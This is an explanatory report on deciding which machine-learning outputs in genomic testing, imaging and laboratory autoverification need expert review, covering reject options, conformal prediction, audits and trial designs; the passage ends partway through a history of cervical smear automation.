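# Which machine-learning results in genomics and diagnostics need expert review, and what trials against human analysts show

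## What happens between a patient's sample and a signed report?

Clinical genetic testing searches a patient's DNA for the cause of a disease. For a child with an undiagnosed rare disorder, a laboratory may read the whole genome or only the exome, the roughly 2% that codes for proteins. Software compares the child's DNA with a reference sequence and lists the variants, the places where the two differ. A genome has about four million variants, nearly all harmless, according to *Artificial intelligence enables comprehensive genome interpretation and nomination of candidate diagnoses* (De La Vega, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021).

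Nobody can read four million entries, so software does most of the sorting. A growing share of that software uses machine learning, which picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Screening programmes also use machine learning to read mammograms and other images. It makes mistakes in both settings, so someone has to decide which outputs an expert checks before the patient hears anything. Following a single case is the easiest way to see where an expert could step in.

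*Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical exome sequencing* (Pan, Danley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old boy, one of 822 children whose exomes a hospital laboratory in Pittsburgh read between 2021 and 2024. He had developmental delay, intellectual disability, seizures, migraines and alternating hemiplegia, a paralysis that comes and goes on either side of the body. Earlier tests of his chromosomes and three single genes had found nothing.

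### From blood to variant calls

A genetic counsellor at the laboratory reads the clinical records and enters the symptoms as terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the features of disease. The ranking software later relies heavily on these terms, so the counsellor's choices affect what it ranks first. In Pittsburgh the number of terms made no clear difference to the diagnostic yield, the share of tested patients who receive a confirmed diagnosis. The yield did seem to depend on how specific the terms were. Of the children with "absent speech", 33% got a diagnosis, compared with 7% of those with "abdominal pain". Software can also extract terms from clinic notes. It finds more than people do, but some are spurious. *Best practices for the interpretation and reporting of clinical whole genome sequencing* (Austin-Tse, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2022), a guide from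 a group of North American laboratories, recommends that staff review the symptoms before testing begins.

Technicians then extract DNA from the blood, and a sequencing machine reads it in short fragments. Software aligns each fragment to its place on the reference sequence and makes variant calls, statements that a variant is present in the sample. Because a call can be wrong, the Pittsburgh laboratory accepts one only where at least ten fragments cover the position and at least 20% of them carry the change.

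Quality checks at this stage are mostly automatic, and people get involved when one fails. According to Genomics England's *Rare Disease Genome Analysis Guide*, the pipeline that serves England's National Health Service (NHS) rejects samples with more than 3% contamination from someone else's DNA. It also checks the recorded sex and family relationships against the DNA, and mismatches go back to the hospital laboratory as queries.

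Some faults get past these checks. When neighbouring letters of DNA change together, the software may list each letter as a separate variant. In one Pittsburgh case it listed four, and an analyst had to merge them into the single actual variant. *Enhanced Exome Sequencing Improves the Genetic Diagnosis of Deafblindness* (Cifuentes, Diñeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault on both of the commercial platforms it compared. Each platform listed two one-letter changes and predicted a different altered protein for each, but the patient had one combined change that produces a third altered protein.

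### From a hundred thousand variants to a short list

*Evaluating seven bioinformatics platforms for tertiary analysis of genomic data* (2025) reports that an exome contains about 100,000 variants on average. Software annotates each variant with database information on how common it is, how it affects the protein, and whether anyone has reported it in a patient. The software also adds predictions of harm, such as CADD, a machine-learning score that Duong and Solomon describe as routine in laboratories worldwide in *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics* (2025).

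The software next filters out common variants, because a variant much more common than a disease is unlikely to cause it. In *Evaluating Genome Sequencing Strategies*, a German hospital study, Kaschta, Post and colleagues kept variants with a population frequency below 1% for recessive diseases, which need two damaged copies of a gene, and below 0.1% for dominant diseases, which need only one. They also kept variants that the literature already ties to disease. Among the laboratories that Austin-Tse and colleagues polled, filters left an average of between 66 and 314 variants in a typical case. The software therefore discards more than 99.99% of the four million variants in a genome without anyone looking at them. People set the cut-offs, and the guide tells laboratories to prove before launch that the filters keep known disease-causing variants.

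The software then ranks the remaining variants. The commercial platform in Pittsburgh tags its top ten "most likely" and the rest of its list, up to about 200, "candidate". The laboratory adds preset searches, including one for secondary findings, which are medically important results unrelated to the reason for testing. In the boy's case, the platform tagged two variants "most likely", one in the gene *MAPK8IP3* and the other in *ATP1A3*. Variants in either gene can cause neurological disease, and his mother carried neither of the boy's variants.

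### Classification, the family and the signature

An analyst now checks what the gene in each flagged variant does, whether the change would damage it, and whether the resulting disease resembles the patient's. The analyst also places the variant in one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain, likely pathogenic or pathogenic. "Likely" means more than about 90% certain. A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is one for which the evidence is too sparse or conflicting to place it in any of the other four classes.

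The rules for choosing a class are the ACMG/AMP criteria, which two American professional bodies published in 2015 and experts have since refined. They list 28 kinds of evidence, each of which counts for or against harm with a set strength. For example, a variant's presence in many healthy people counts toward benign, and its appearance in a sick child when neither parent has it counts strongly toward pathogenic. Further rules combine the evidence into a class. Software can gather much of this evidence and propose a class, but its accuracy varies by the type of variant.

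Weighing the evidence on a variant still requires judgement. In *Clinical Interpretation and Implications of Whole-Genome Sequencing*, Dewey, Grove and colleagues (2014) had six professionals independently classify the same 18 variants. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more closely, at 0.83, on whether a variant belonged in a report.

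Classifying a variant as pathogenic does not establish that it explains the patient's illness, which has to be judged separately. In *Exploring the strengths and limitations of AI-driven variant prioritization versus manual curation*, Moushib, Moreno-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) ran two AI platforms on 22 patients with unexplained immune disorders. The platforms put forward 14 strong candidates, 13 of them pathogenic or likely pathogenic, but only one explained a patient's illness. Most of the others damaged one copy of a gene that causes disease only when both copies fail, so those patients were carriers.

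Both of the boy's variants were classified as uncertain until a sample from his father arrived. The father carried the *MAPK8IP3* variant, and the laboratory downgraded it to likely benign. He did not carry the *ATP1A3* variant, so it had arisen new in his son, and the laboratory upgraded it to likely pathogenic. *ATP1A3* is a known cause of alternating hemiplegia. The software, which had only the mother's data, had given both variants the same tag. Parents' DNA helps both people and software. In Pittsburgh, 33% of cases with both parents sequenced ended in an uncertain result, compared with 55% of cases with only the child sequenced.

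Before reporting, the laboratory confirms many findings with a second test, often Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads one short stretch of DNA at a time. Some high-quality calls are exempt. The laboratory leaves variants in the two benign classes out of the report and includes secondary findings only if the family agreed to receive them. A genetic counsellor and a laboratory director review the selected variants before the report becomes final. In England, Genomics England supplies the shortlist of variants and states that it performs no clinical interpretation. NHS laboratory staff review and confirm the findings, then write and authorise the report. Law and accreditation rules determine who may sign it.

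### Screening images, sensitivity and specificity

A mammogram involves fewer steps. A radiographer takes the images, and software may mark suspicious areas and score the examination for the likelihood of cancer. One or two radiologists read the images; European programmes usually use two. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides. The woman then gets either a normal result or an appointment for more tests.

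Two numbers measure how well a reader, human or machine, performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases found, and specificity is the share of non-cases correctly cleared. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have cancer. Software that flags 8 of the 10 and clears 891 of the 990 women without cancer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It also flags the other 99 women without cancer, so fewer than one in thirteen of the 107 women it flags has cancer. Both numbers depend on a reference standard, the answer treated as correct, which for a mammogram might be a biopsy or a few years of follow-up.

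The same trade-off governs the variant filters. Looser cut-offs catch more of the true causes and send more harmless variants to the analyst.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the oldest arrangement, a person does the analysis with help from software. In the manual arm of the immune-disorder study, for example, software annotated the variants and filtered them using fixed cut-offs, and clinical geneticists reviewed all that remained.

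Alternatively, the software proposes an answer and a person approves every output. The Pittsburgh laboratory works this way, as does ARUP, an American reference laboratory that says its staff personally review and interpret each case. This is full human review because a qualified person examines each result and can change or stop it before release.

In triage, software sorts cases so that people review some more closely than others. Talos, an open-source tool, rechecks the stored genomes of undiagnosed patients and flags only variants with new evidence, so analysts don't re-examine families with no flagged variants. Lab Manager's *Automated Genomic Reanalysis Helps Laboratories Scale Rare Disease Diagnostics* reports that, in tests on families with both parents sequenced, Talos flagged a median of 1.3 variants per family and recovered about 90% of the diagnoses already made.

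Autonomous release removes the person from the individual case altogether. A woman whose normal mammogram result rests on software alone would be an example.

These definitions depend on whether a person examined the case, which is not always clear. A director who personally reviews every report still sees almost none of the patient's variants, because filters remove the rest first. A director who signs a negative report is therefore vouching that the filters did not remove a variant that should have been reported.

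### Why expert time is the constraint

The physical test can be fast. Pediatrics Nationwide's *Genomic Analysis* (2025) reports that one children's hospital's quickest time from receiving a sample to a result is three days. *Implementation of comprehensive genome analysis in clinical sequencing at an academic institution* (2026) describes a laboratory where a routine report takes three to four months, partly because the laboratory waits to fill a batch of samples. The other causes it lists are all types of analysis.

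Published estimates of expert time per case differ by a factor of several hundred.

| Source | Expert time per case | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey and colleagues, 2014 | about 81–114 hours | 90–127 variants at a median of 54 minutes each, multiplied out; genomes of healthy adults |
| De La Vega and colleagues, 2021 | 50–100 hours | estimate for full review of 100 variants |
| Austin-Tse and colleagues, 2022 | 7.3 hours | average across North American laboratories |
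| Moushib and colleagues, 2026 | 4–8 hours by hand, 1–2 with AI | estimate for hard immune-disorder cases |
| Cifuentes and colleagues, 2026 | 12.1 or 17.6 minutes | one geneticist's recorded times on two platforms, ten cases |

The review times in the table come from different kinds of cases and reviews, so they don't simply show machines getting faster. The 2014 team studied people with no disease, so they had no symptoms to narrow the search. The estimate of 50 to 100 hours is for a review that laboratories mostly did not carry out. De La Vega and colleagues add that in practice analysts looked at only about ten variants per case. The figure in minutes comes from patients with a narrow set of symptoms, and the geneticist read each case twice, once per platform, so half the readings were of a case the geneticist had already seen. For an unselected child, one to eight hours looks like the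 realistic range today. Pan and colleagues still cite the 2014 study for 20 to 40 hours per exome, although the study's own counts multiply out to at least double that.

Evidence for the time AI saves is similarly weak. In *Balancing automation and expertise* (2026), a British study of genes that cause lupus, AI cut the number of variants needing manual review across the cohort from 8,391 to 2,906. The study calculated the drop from 699 analyst hours to 242 by assuming five minutes per variant, not by timing the reviews.

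Few in the field dispute that people are the bottleneck. Duong and Solomon note that there are too few clinical geneticists, and that cases without an answer take especially long. An analyst who finds a convincing pathogenic variant can often stop, but one who finds nothing has no obvious stopping point and widens the search to more genes, then perhaps to the whole exome.

Northern Ireland's part of the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme, shows how limiting analysts' workload can delay diagnoses. *A Novel Approach to Interrogating Whole Genome Sequencing Data* (2026) reports that staff first searched only lists of genes with well-established links to the patient's condition, to keep the workload manageable. This search led to diagnoses for 14.1% of the cohort. A slower, more laborious second search, using ranking software across a wider set of genes, led to diagnoses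 for another 6.1%. Those patients waited a median of 1,766.5 days for a diagnosis, compared with 644.5 days for those diagnosed in the first search.

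## How can a laboratory work out which results need human review?

When an expert checks a result that was already correct, another patient waits longer. A laboratory therefore needs to estimate, before anyone opens a case, whether a review is likely to be worth that delay. The calculation is short, but reliable numbers for it are hard to find.

### The review threshold

Suppose software has produced a result, and p is the chance that it is wrong. Releasing an error does harm L. A reviewer catches a share d of errors, so a review prevents an expected harm of p × d × L. The review also takes time, which costs c. And reviewers sometimes overturn results that were right, so let h be the expected harm from this for each correct result they review. Review pays when

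p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·h

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(dL + h) > c + h. The review threshold, the estimated chance of error above which a result goes to a person, is therefore

threshold = (c + h) / (dL + h)

As an invented example, let c be 50, h be 10 and d be 0.8, with costs and harms in the same unit. If an error would lead to needless surgery, L might be 20,000. The threshold is then 60/16,010, or about 0.37%, and a person should review any result more likely than that to be wrong. If a routine follow-up appointment would expose the error, L might be 1,000, and the threshold rises to 60/810, or about 7.4%. A result with a 2% chance of error needs review in the first case but not in the second. A laboratory will need several thresholds, because a missed treatable disease and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Some harms can't be given a numerical value, and the laboratory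 then decides on ethical grounds who reviews the result.

The reviewer's skill, d, affects the threshold as much as the harm, L, does. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the stricter threshold doubles to about 0.75%, so fewer cases qualify for review when reviewers are less skilled. A laboratory with weak reviewers would probably do better to improve its reviewing than to review fewer cases. If dL is smaller than c, the threshold exceeds 100% and no review is worthwhile.

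A review is also worthless if it can't change what the laboratory does, however much the reviewer knows. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this with a chest X-ray classifier and five radiologists, who looked for five conditions on 500 images. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the opinions that added more information tended to be the ones that improved the decision. The team then weighted a false alarm five times as heavily as a missed finding, so acting made sense only if a condition was at least five-sixths likely. Under that weighting, the radiologist's opinion never changed the best action in 18 of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, 97% of reviews had no estimated value.

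Some expert reviews in genetics also make no difference to the patient, such as deciding whether a variant is benign or likely benign when the laboratory reports neither class.

### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition machine that may decline to answer, first in 1957 and then in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine should decline when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from declining. If the reviewer is perfect (d = 1 and h = 0), the review threshold reduces to Chow's rule, c/L. In the 20,000 example, this gives a threshold of 0.25%, compared with 0.37% when allowing for fallible reviewers.

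Chow's rule requires someone to measure the burden of a review and the harm of an error in the same unit, which many laboratories can't or won't do. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that two other ways of setting the goal lead to the same kind of rule. A laboratory can set the highest error rate it will accept among released results and automate as many cases as that allows, or it can set the share of cases to automate and minimise the errors among them. Either way, the best policy is to release results whose expected harm is below a cut-off and review the rest.

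That cut-off is usually looser than the target error rate. Suppose a laboratory accepts an average error rate of 0.5% among released results. If most of those results are almost certainly right, the least certain result released might have a 3% chance of being wrong. The laboratory can therefore meet its target and still release individual results that a reviewer should have seen.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

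Nobody knows p for a given case, so the laboratory uses the software's confidence scores and releases the highest-scoring results without review. Researchers call this selective prediction, and the share of cases released is the coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual way to evaluate it. Researchers keep the most confident fraction of cases, count the errors among them, and repeat this for every fraction. The resulting risk-coverage curve shows how many errors the laboratory accepts for each extra case it automates.

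*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) gives one point on such a curve for brain-tumour MRI. Two models each classified about 96.3% of all scans correctly, and about 98% of the rest when the least certain 5% were held back. In 1,000 scans, that is 36 to 38 errors, with 17 to 19 of them among the 50 scans sent to a radiologist. About one in three of those 50 is misclassified, so they are worth reviewing. The other 19 or so errors are reported unchecked, with high confidence scores.

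The genetic classifier in *Ligand distances as key predictors of pathogenicity and function in NMDA receptors*, which covers variants in the genes for a group of receptors on nerve cells, did worse. The researchers tested it on variants from ClinVar, a public database of variant classifications, and counted only those within the most confident 75% of its predictions. It got 39 of 44 right, an error rate of 11%, which is above both thresholds worked out earlier. The sample is small, but on these figures a laboratory would have to hold back far more than a quarter of variants for review before it released any.

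Selective prediction does not consider whether the reviewer would do better than the software. If an image is too blurred for the software to classify reliably, the radiologist may struggle with it too, and review then takes time without correcting anything. Learning to defer tries to solve this by training the software to predict where a person would do better. For comparison, Shah and colleagues built one such system. They labelled past cases by whether the radiologist's answer had led to a better action than the classifier's answer alone, then trained a second model to predict that label for new cases.

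The method needs past cases with a known answer and a recorded human opinion. It also assumes that the analysts stay the same, so a laboratory that hires new ones may have to collect its training data again. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does not cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability, and it warns that error rates can differ between groups of patients.

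Deferral also changes how reviewers behave. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians made treatment decisions about hospital patients. Some worked alone, some saw every AI prediction, and some saw all predictions except those the system withheld as potentially harmful. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, but increased false negatives. So d depends partly on what the laboratory shows its reviewers, and a value measured under one arrangement may not hold under another.

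### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one, and the laboratory chooses how often the list should contain the right answer. The method needs a calibration set of past cases with known answers. For each case, the software records how far off the model was, usually as one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

Suppose a laboratory has 99 calibration cases and wants its lists to be right 90% of the time. The cut-off is the 90th smallest recorded value. If that value is 0.7, the software lists every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3 for a new case. If the model gives 80% to "benign" and 20% to "cancer", the list contains only "benign", and the laboratory can release the result without review. If the split is 60% to 40%, the list contains both answers and a person decides. A person also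 reviews any case with an empty list, which usually means that the case looks unlike anything in the calibration set.

If new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases, the lists are guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is. But a poor model produces more lists that need review.

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, applied conformal prediction to prostate biopsies. On 794 biopsies, their AI system alone made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction set to 99.9% confidence, it made one error and sent 22% of the biopsies to a pathologist. Grading worked much less well. At 80% confidence, only 37% of the 354 cancers got a single, correct grade, and 18% got a list of possible grades that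 didn't include the correct one.

The promised error rate covers all cases, including those sent to a person, but the errors occur among the cases that are not. Olsson and colleagues' one error in 794 biopsies is therefore one error in the 619 that would not have been reviewed. The difference between the two rates becomes serious when the software sends most cases for review. If the software's lists of possible answers omit the right one in 10 of 100 cases, and only 50 of the lists contain a single answer, as many as 10 of those 50 answers could be wrong.

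A good overall rate can also hide a bad rate for the patients who matter most. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that predicts whether people with lung cancer will die within two years, using 123 patients, of whom 28 died. At first the system sent every case to a person. The team then made a reasonable correction, adjusting the scores for the lower death rate in this group, and review fell to 42.5% of cases. The model's lists of possible outcomes still contained the right answer about 91% of the time, but the system cleared without human review 39% of the patients who went on to die.

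If 23% of patients die and the lists may be wrong for 10% of all patients, nearly all of those errors can fall on the patients who die. The guarantee then covers only about 56% of them. One remedy is a separate cut-off for each answer, but each cut-off needs its own calibration cases. A 10% limit on missed deaths requires at least nine deaths in the calibration set, and Li and colleagues' sets of 31 patients contained about seven on average. With separate cut-offs, the system cleared under 2% of the patients who died, but only because it sent 96% of all cases back for review. By the same formula, a 1% limit needs 99 confirmed cases, and few laboratories will have that many for a rare genetic disease.

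Separate cut-offs work well where data are plentiful. In *Confidence-based prediction of antibiotic resistance at the patient level*, Inda-Díaz, Johnning and colleagues (2026) used results for 1.6 million bacterial samples from 30 European countries. They set one 10% limit for resistant bacteria called susceptible and another for susceptible bacteria called resistant. The observed error rates averaged between 9.3% and 10.1%. But the test samples came from the same surveillance system as the calibration samples, so the study doesn't show whether error rates would stay near the limit in a new setting.

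A system can be set so cautiously that every result still needs human review. In *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025), the system sent 90.4% of images to a specialist, flagged 9.5% as urgent and approved none by itself. This may help a hospital read urgent images first, but it does not reduce the number of images people have to read.

Genomic medicine has made little use of conformal prediction so far. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025) found only a few examples, including inherited risk scores for common diseases and predictions of which drugs will work against a tumour. The closest equivalent in routine use is a cruder model that flags which variant calls need a confirmatory test.

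### When the estimated chance of error is wrong

The threshold is reliable only if the estimate of p is accurate. When a model is well calibrated, 99% of the results it scores as 99% certain are right, but many models are not well calibrated. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening for retinal disease, lists of possible answers built from the models' raw scores contained the correct answer in 0% to 37% of cases. Conformal prediction brought this rate close to the target, though only as an average over patients.

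When the threshold for review is strict, a miscalibrated model can lead the laboratory to release results it should have reviewed. Suppose a model gives a result a 0.2% chance of error when the true chance is 2%. With L at 20,000, the laboratory releases it, although a review would have prevented an expected harm of 320 at a cost of about 60. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate cut-offs for different classes of result. The simplest way to check calibration is to group past cases by confidence score and count the actual errors in each group.

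Even a correctly set threshold can fail when a laboratory changes scanners. When Olsson and colleagues tested their system on images from a scanner it had not trained on, its error rate exceeded the promised limit at every confidence level. The same happened with slides from other laboratories. A statistical comparison needed only 10 to 49 slides to detect the change. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends that developers test a threshold on outside data and then freeze it before use. A laboratory that changes its equipment or begins serving a different population should treat its old threshold as no longer valid.

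Some cases, including many involving rare diseases, are unlike any in the software's training data, and a confidence score may not reveal this. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these novel cases from ambiguous ones, where the evidence supports more than one answer. A model often gives an ambiguous case a middling score, but it may give a novel case a very high one because it was never trained to score such cases lower. Novel cases therefore need a separate check that compares the input with the training data, regardless of the model's answer.

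The harm may also be greater for some groups of patients than for others. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that selective prediction can affect groups differently. A laboratory should therefore count errors separately for each group it serves, which again requires enough cases in each.

### When reviewers run out of time

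The formula treats c as fixed, but in a busy laboratory c depends on the queue, because an analyst who takes one case delays the others. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) addresses this situation, where nobody can assign a value to c but the number of reviews is limited. The laboratory then ranks its cases and reviews them from the top until time runs out.

A laboratory should rank results by the expected benefit of review, which can give a different order from ranking by the chance of error. For example, one result might have a 5% chance of error and an L of 1,000, and another a 1% chance and an L of 20,000. With the earlier values of c, h and d, reviewing the first would lose about 20 on average, and reviewing the second would gain about 100. Software that sorts by confidence alone would wrongly put the first result ahead of the second for review.

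### Auditing the results nobody checks

If people review only flagged cases, the laboratory learns about errors only in those cases. Its records may show reviewers catching many mistakes while others go unnoticed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system with this problem, which gets feedback late and only on the cases it defers. Such a system could become overconfident about a type of case and never receive the evidence needed to correct it.

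The remedy is a random audit, in which experts analyse a sample of all released results from scratch without seeing the software's answer. It is worth sampling extra cases from just below the threshold, where a small error in p would change the decision. Adding some cases with known errors, without telling the experts, also lets the laboratory measure d.

An audit can find no errors even when the true error rate is above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero errors in 100 cases is therefore still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

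To support the stricter threshold of 0.37%, an audit needs about 800 cases with no errors, or about 1,000 if the auditors catch only 80% of errors. The looser threshold of 7.4% needs about 50. When an audit finds one error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7 divided by the number of cases. The single error that Olsson and colleagues found in 619 released biopsies is therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 0.8%, about twice the stricter threshold. The uncertainty is larger still because the biopsies came from only 123 men.

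### Which trial supplies which number

A human-machine trial scores an algorithm, alone or with people, against people working without it. No single design measures every term in the formula.

| Design | What researchers do | What it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective replay | run software on stored cases with known outcomes | p at each confidence score; share of cases software could release | c, d and h |
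| Reader study on an enriched set | give experts a selection with extra disease in it, with and without the software | d and h; rough reading times | p in ordinary patients |
| Paired prospective study | put each new patient through both the old process and the new one | p in current patients; c; how often the two processes disagree | L |
| Randomised trial | let chance decide which process each patient gets | differences in missed disease, harm and total work | which step caused the difference |

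Replays are cheap and can cover very large numbers of cases, but they don't show how reviewers would respond to the software. The stored outcomes also depend on decisions made under the old process. If a radiologist dismissed a shadow years ago and nobody took a biopsy, the replay may count the software's flag on that shadow as a false alarm even if the software was right.

Reader studies use enriched sets because disease is rare, and a study on ordinary mammograms would need thousands of images to include a few dozen cancers. Enrichment badly distorts some results, including the share of flagged women who have cancer. The software in the earlier screening example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In a set where half the women have cancer, eight of every nine women it flags have the disease, compared with fewer than one in thirteen in ordinary screening. Readers in a study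 also know that no patient depends on them and may expect to find more disease, so even d and h may not be the same in ordinary screening.

A paired prospective study runs the existing and new processes on the same current patients, with reviewers working under normal conditions, and every disagreement is examined. Because both processes inform each patient's care, the study can't show what would have happened under the new process alone. Cases that both processes clear usually get no further test, so a disease that both miss stays undetected until symptoms appear.

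Randomised trials come closest to measuring what patients care about, because they compare patients' outcomes under each process. In breast screening, one such outcome is interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Interval cancers are rare, so the trials must be very large. The trials also measure the whole process at once. If the new process misses more disease, a laboratory may not be able to tell from the trial alone whether the software made more errors or the reviewers caught fewer.

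### Who decides what the right answer was

All these designs need a reference standard, and in many studies it comes from the same kind of expert as the people being tested. If a pathologist's own diagnosis counts as the truth, any disagreement counts as the machine's error. One pathologist graded the biopsies used to train Olsson and colleagues' system and nearly all of those in their main test, so the error rates largely measure agreement with that pathologist. For 87 biopsies graded by 23 pathologists, the system's 80%-confidence lists of possible grades included 83% of those the individual pathologists gave, which suggests that much of its uncertainty reflected real disagreement among experts.

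Shah and colleagues reduced the problem by scoring each radiologist against the majority of the other four. This keeps a radiologist's own reading out of the standard used to score it, but it can't expose a mistake that all five tend to make. *Large language models for breast cancer treatment planning* raises the further objection that doctors' own decisions varied too much to provide a single standard for judging an AI system. Variant classification has the same weakness, since Dewey and colleagues found only moderate agreement among six professionals. Testing a prediction score against expert classifications can also be circular, because the experts may have used that score as evidence when they classified the variants.

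The best reference standards use evidence that is independent of both the experts and the software, such as a biopsy or, in the Pittsburgh boy's case, his father's DNA. This evidence is slow to obtain and often missing, particularly for patients with negative results.

### Measuring workload

Studies report savings in cases read, minutes spent, or candidates per case (the variants or image marks that an expert must consider). The same change can produce very different savings on each measure. If a laboratory has 60 easy cases that take two minutes each and 40 hard ones that take ten, software that clears all the easy cases cuts the number read by 60% but the time by only 23%, from 520 minutes to 400. This gap is probably common, because software usually gives its highest confidence scores to easy cases.

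Counts of candidates have the same flaw. The British lupus study allowed five minutes for every variant, but the variants left after a good filter probably take longest. Li and colleagues point out that counting urgent flags as automated decisions also overstates savings. They count flagged cases as review because someone still has to look at each one. Minutes matter most for the formula because they determine c, and ideally researchers would measure them during real work. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer research* recommends measuring mental workload as well, since a day spent entirely on hard cases may tire a reader in ways that review times don't show.

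## Which results are already released without an expert looking?

In some large hospitals, most blood-test results reach the doctor without a laboratory specialist looking at them. Laboratories call this autoverification. Staff write fixed rules, and software releases every result that breaks none of them. The process seldom involves machine learning.

### How a blood result comes to be held

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the rules at a Turkish university hospital whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. For most tests, the software releases values inside the normal range, widened slightly to allow for measurement error, and holds the rest. If the laboratory's control samples give wrong values, or the analyser detects a clot, the result goes to a specialist. Critical values, which are extreme enough to indicate danger to the patient,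 always go to a specialist, and the laboratory alerts the clinician.

Consistency rules compare different results from the same patient. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so a direct value above the total must be an error. A potassium above 7 mmol/L with low calcium suggests that an additive from another type of blood tube got into the sample.

The delta check compares a result with the patient's previous one and holds it if the change is larger than ordinary variation would explain. The limit, as a percentage, is

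limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVw²)

where CVa is the variation in the measurement and CVw is the natural variation within one person. The √2 is there because the old value and the new one both vary. The 1.96 means that a stable patient exceeds the limit about one time in twenty. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, took the same approach at a Beijing hospital. For TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, they put CVa at 7.1% and CVw at 21.2%, which gives a limit of about 62%. Sodium varies far less, and the Turkish laboratory holds any change above 5%. A delta check can expose swapped samples even when both patients' values look normal, but it can't run on a patient with no earlier result.

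In Türkiye the software released 71% of results, ranging from 98% for LDL cholesterol to 24% for pro-BNP, a marker of heart failure. But it released every result for only 21% of tubes, because one tube usually serves several tests and a specialist looks at it if any result is held. That may be why the median wait fell by only 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 for routine ones. The Beijing system released 75% of thyroid specimens, then 78% after staff adjusted ranges that had held too many, and the median wait dropped from 122 minutes to 89. Of the specimens it still held, 70% were out of range and 26% had failed the delta check.

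There is less evidence on the released results. During the Beijing trial run, two senior technologists re-read 151 of the 4,540 specimens that the software had passed and found no errors, which by the rule of three is still compatible with an error rate of 2%. Laboratories put more effort into testing the rules before launch. The Turkish team spent about six months on this, and Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (2025) tell laboratories to check every rule before the software releases anything.

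### What machine learning adds

Fixed rules hold many results that turn out to be fine. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, tried to reduce this at a hospital in southern Thailand. They took 63,201 blood counts from 2024 and labelled each by whether a person needed to see it, mainly by comparing the analyser's breakdown of white-cell types with a manual count. About 31% needed review. They trained three kinds of model on four-fifths of the counts and tested them on the rest. The best was XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The team set it to catch either 95% or 97.5% of the results that needed review. Multiplied out, the study's percentages give these approximate counts:

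| System | Released, of 12,641 | Released but needed review | Held needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's existing rules | 4,410 | 430 | 4,760 |
| XGBoost at 95% | 7,310 | 190 | 1,620 |
| XGBoost at 97.5% | 6,120 | 100 | 2,710 |

At the 95% setting, the model released two-thirds more results than the rules did and missed fewer than half as many. The comparison probably favours the model, though, because the hospital's rules also hold any count with a haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) below 36%, while the labels did not take red cells into account. Holds for possible anaemia therefore counted as needless, and there must have been many, because haematocrit averaged only 37% among the counts labelled safe to release.

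The study also gave every miss the same weight. Most of the results that needed review had a white-cell breakdown that was somewhat off, but 358 contained blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. A laboratory would want to know the miss rate for blasts alone before switching. The model also has no delta check, which compares a result with the patient's earlier ones, because it handles missing data poorly. It needs testing elsewhere before clinical use.

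### The smear slides that nobody read

Cervical screening laboratories tried releasing results from automated image analysis without expert review long before current AI. In a smear test, a cytoscreener searches a slide of cells under a microscope for abnormal ones. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two machines to help with this, AutoPap and PapNet. PapNet disappeared from the market, and FocalPoint succeeded AutoPap.

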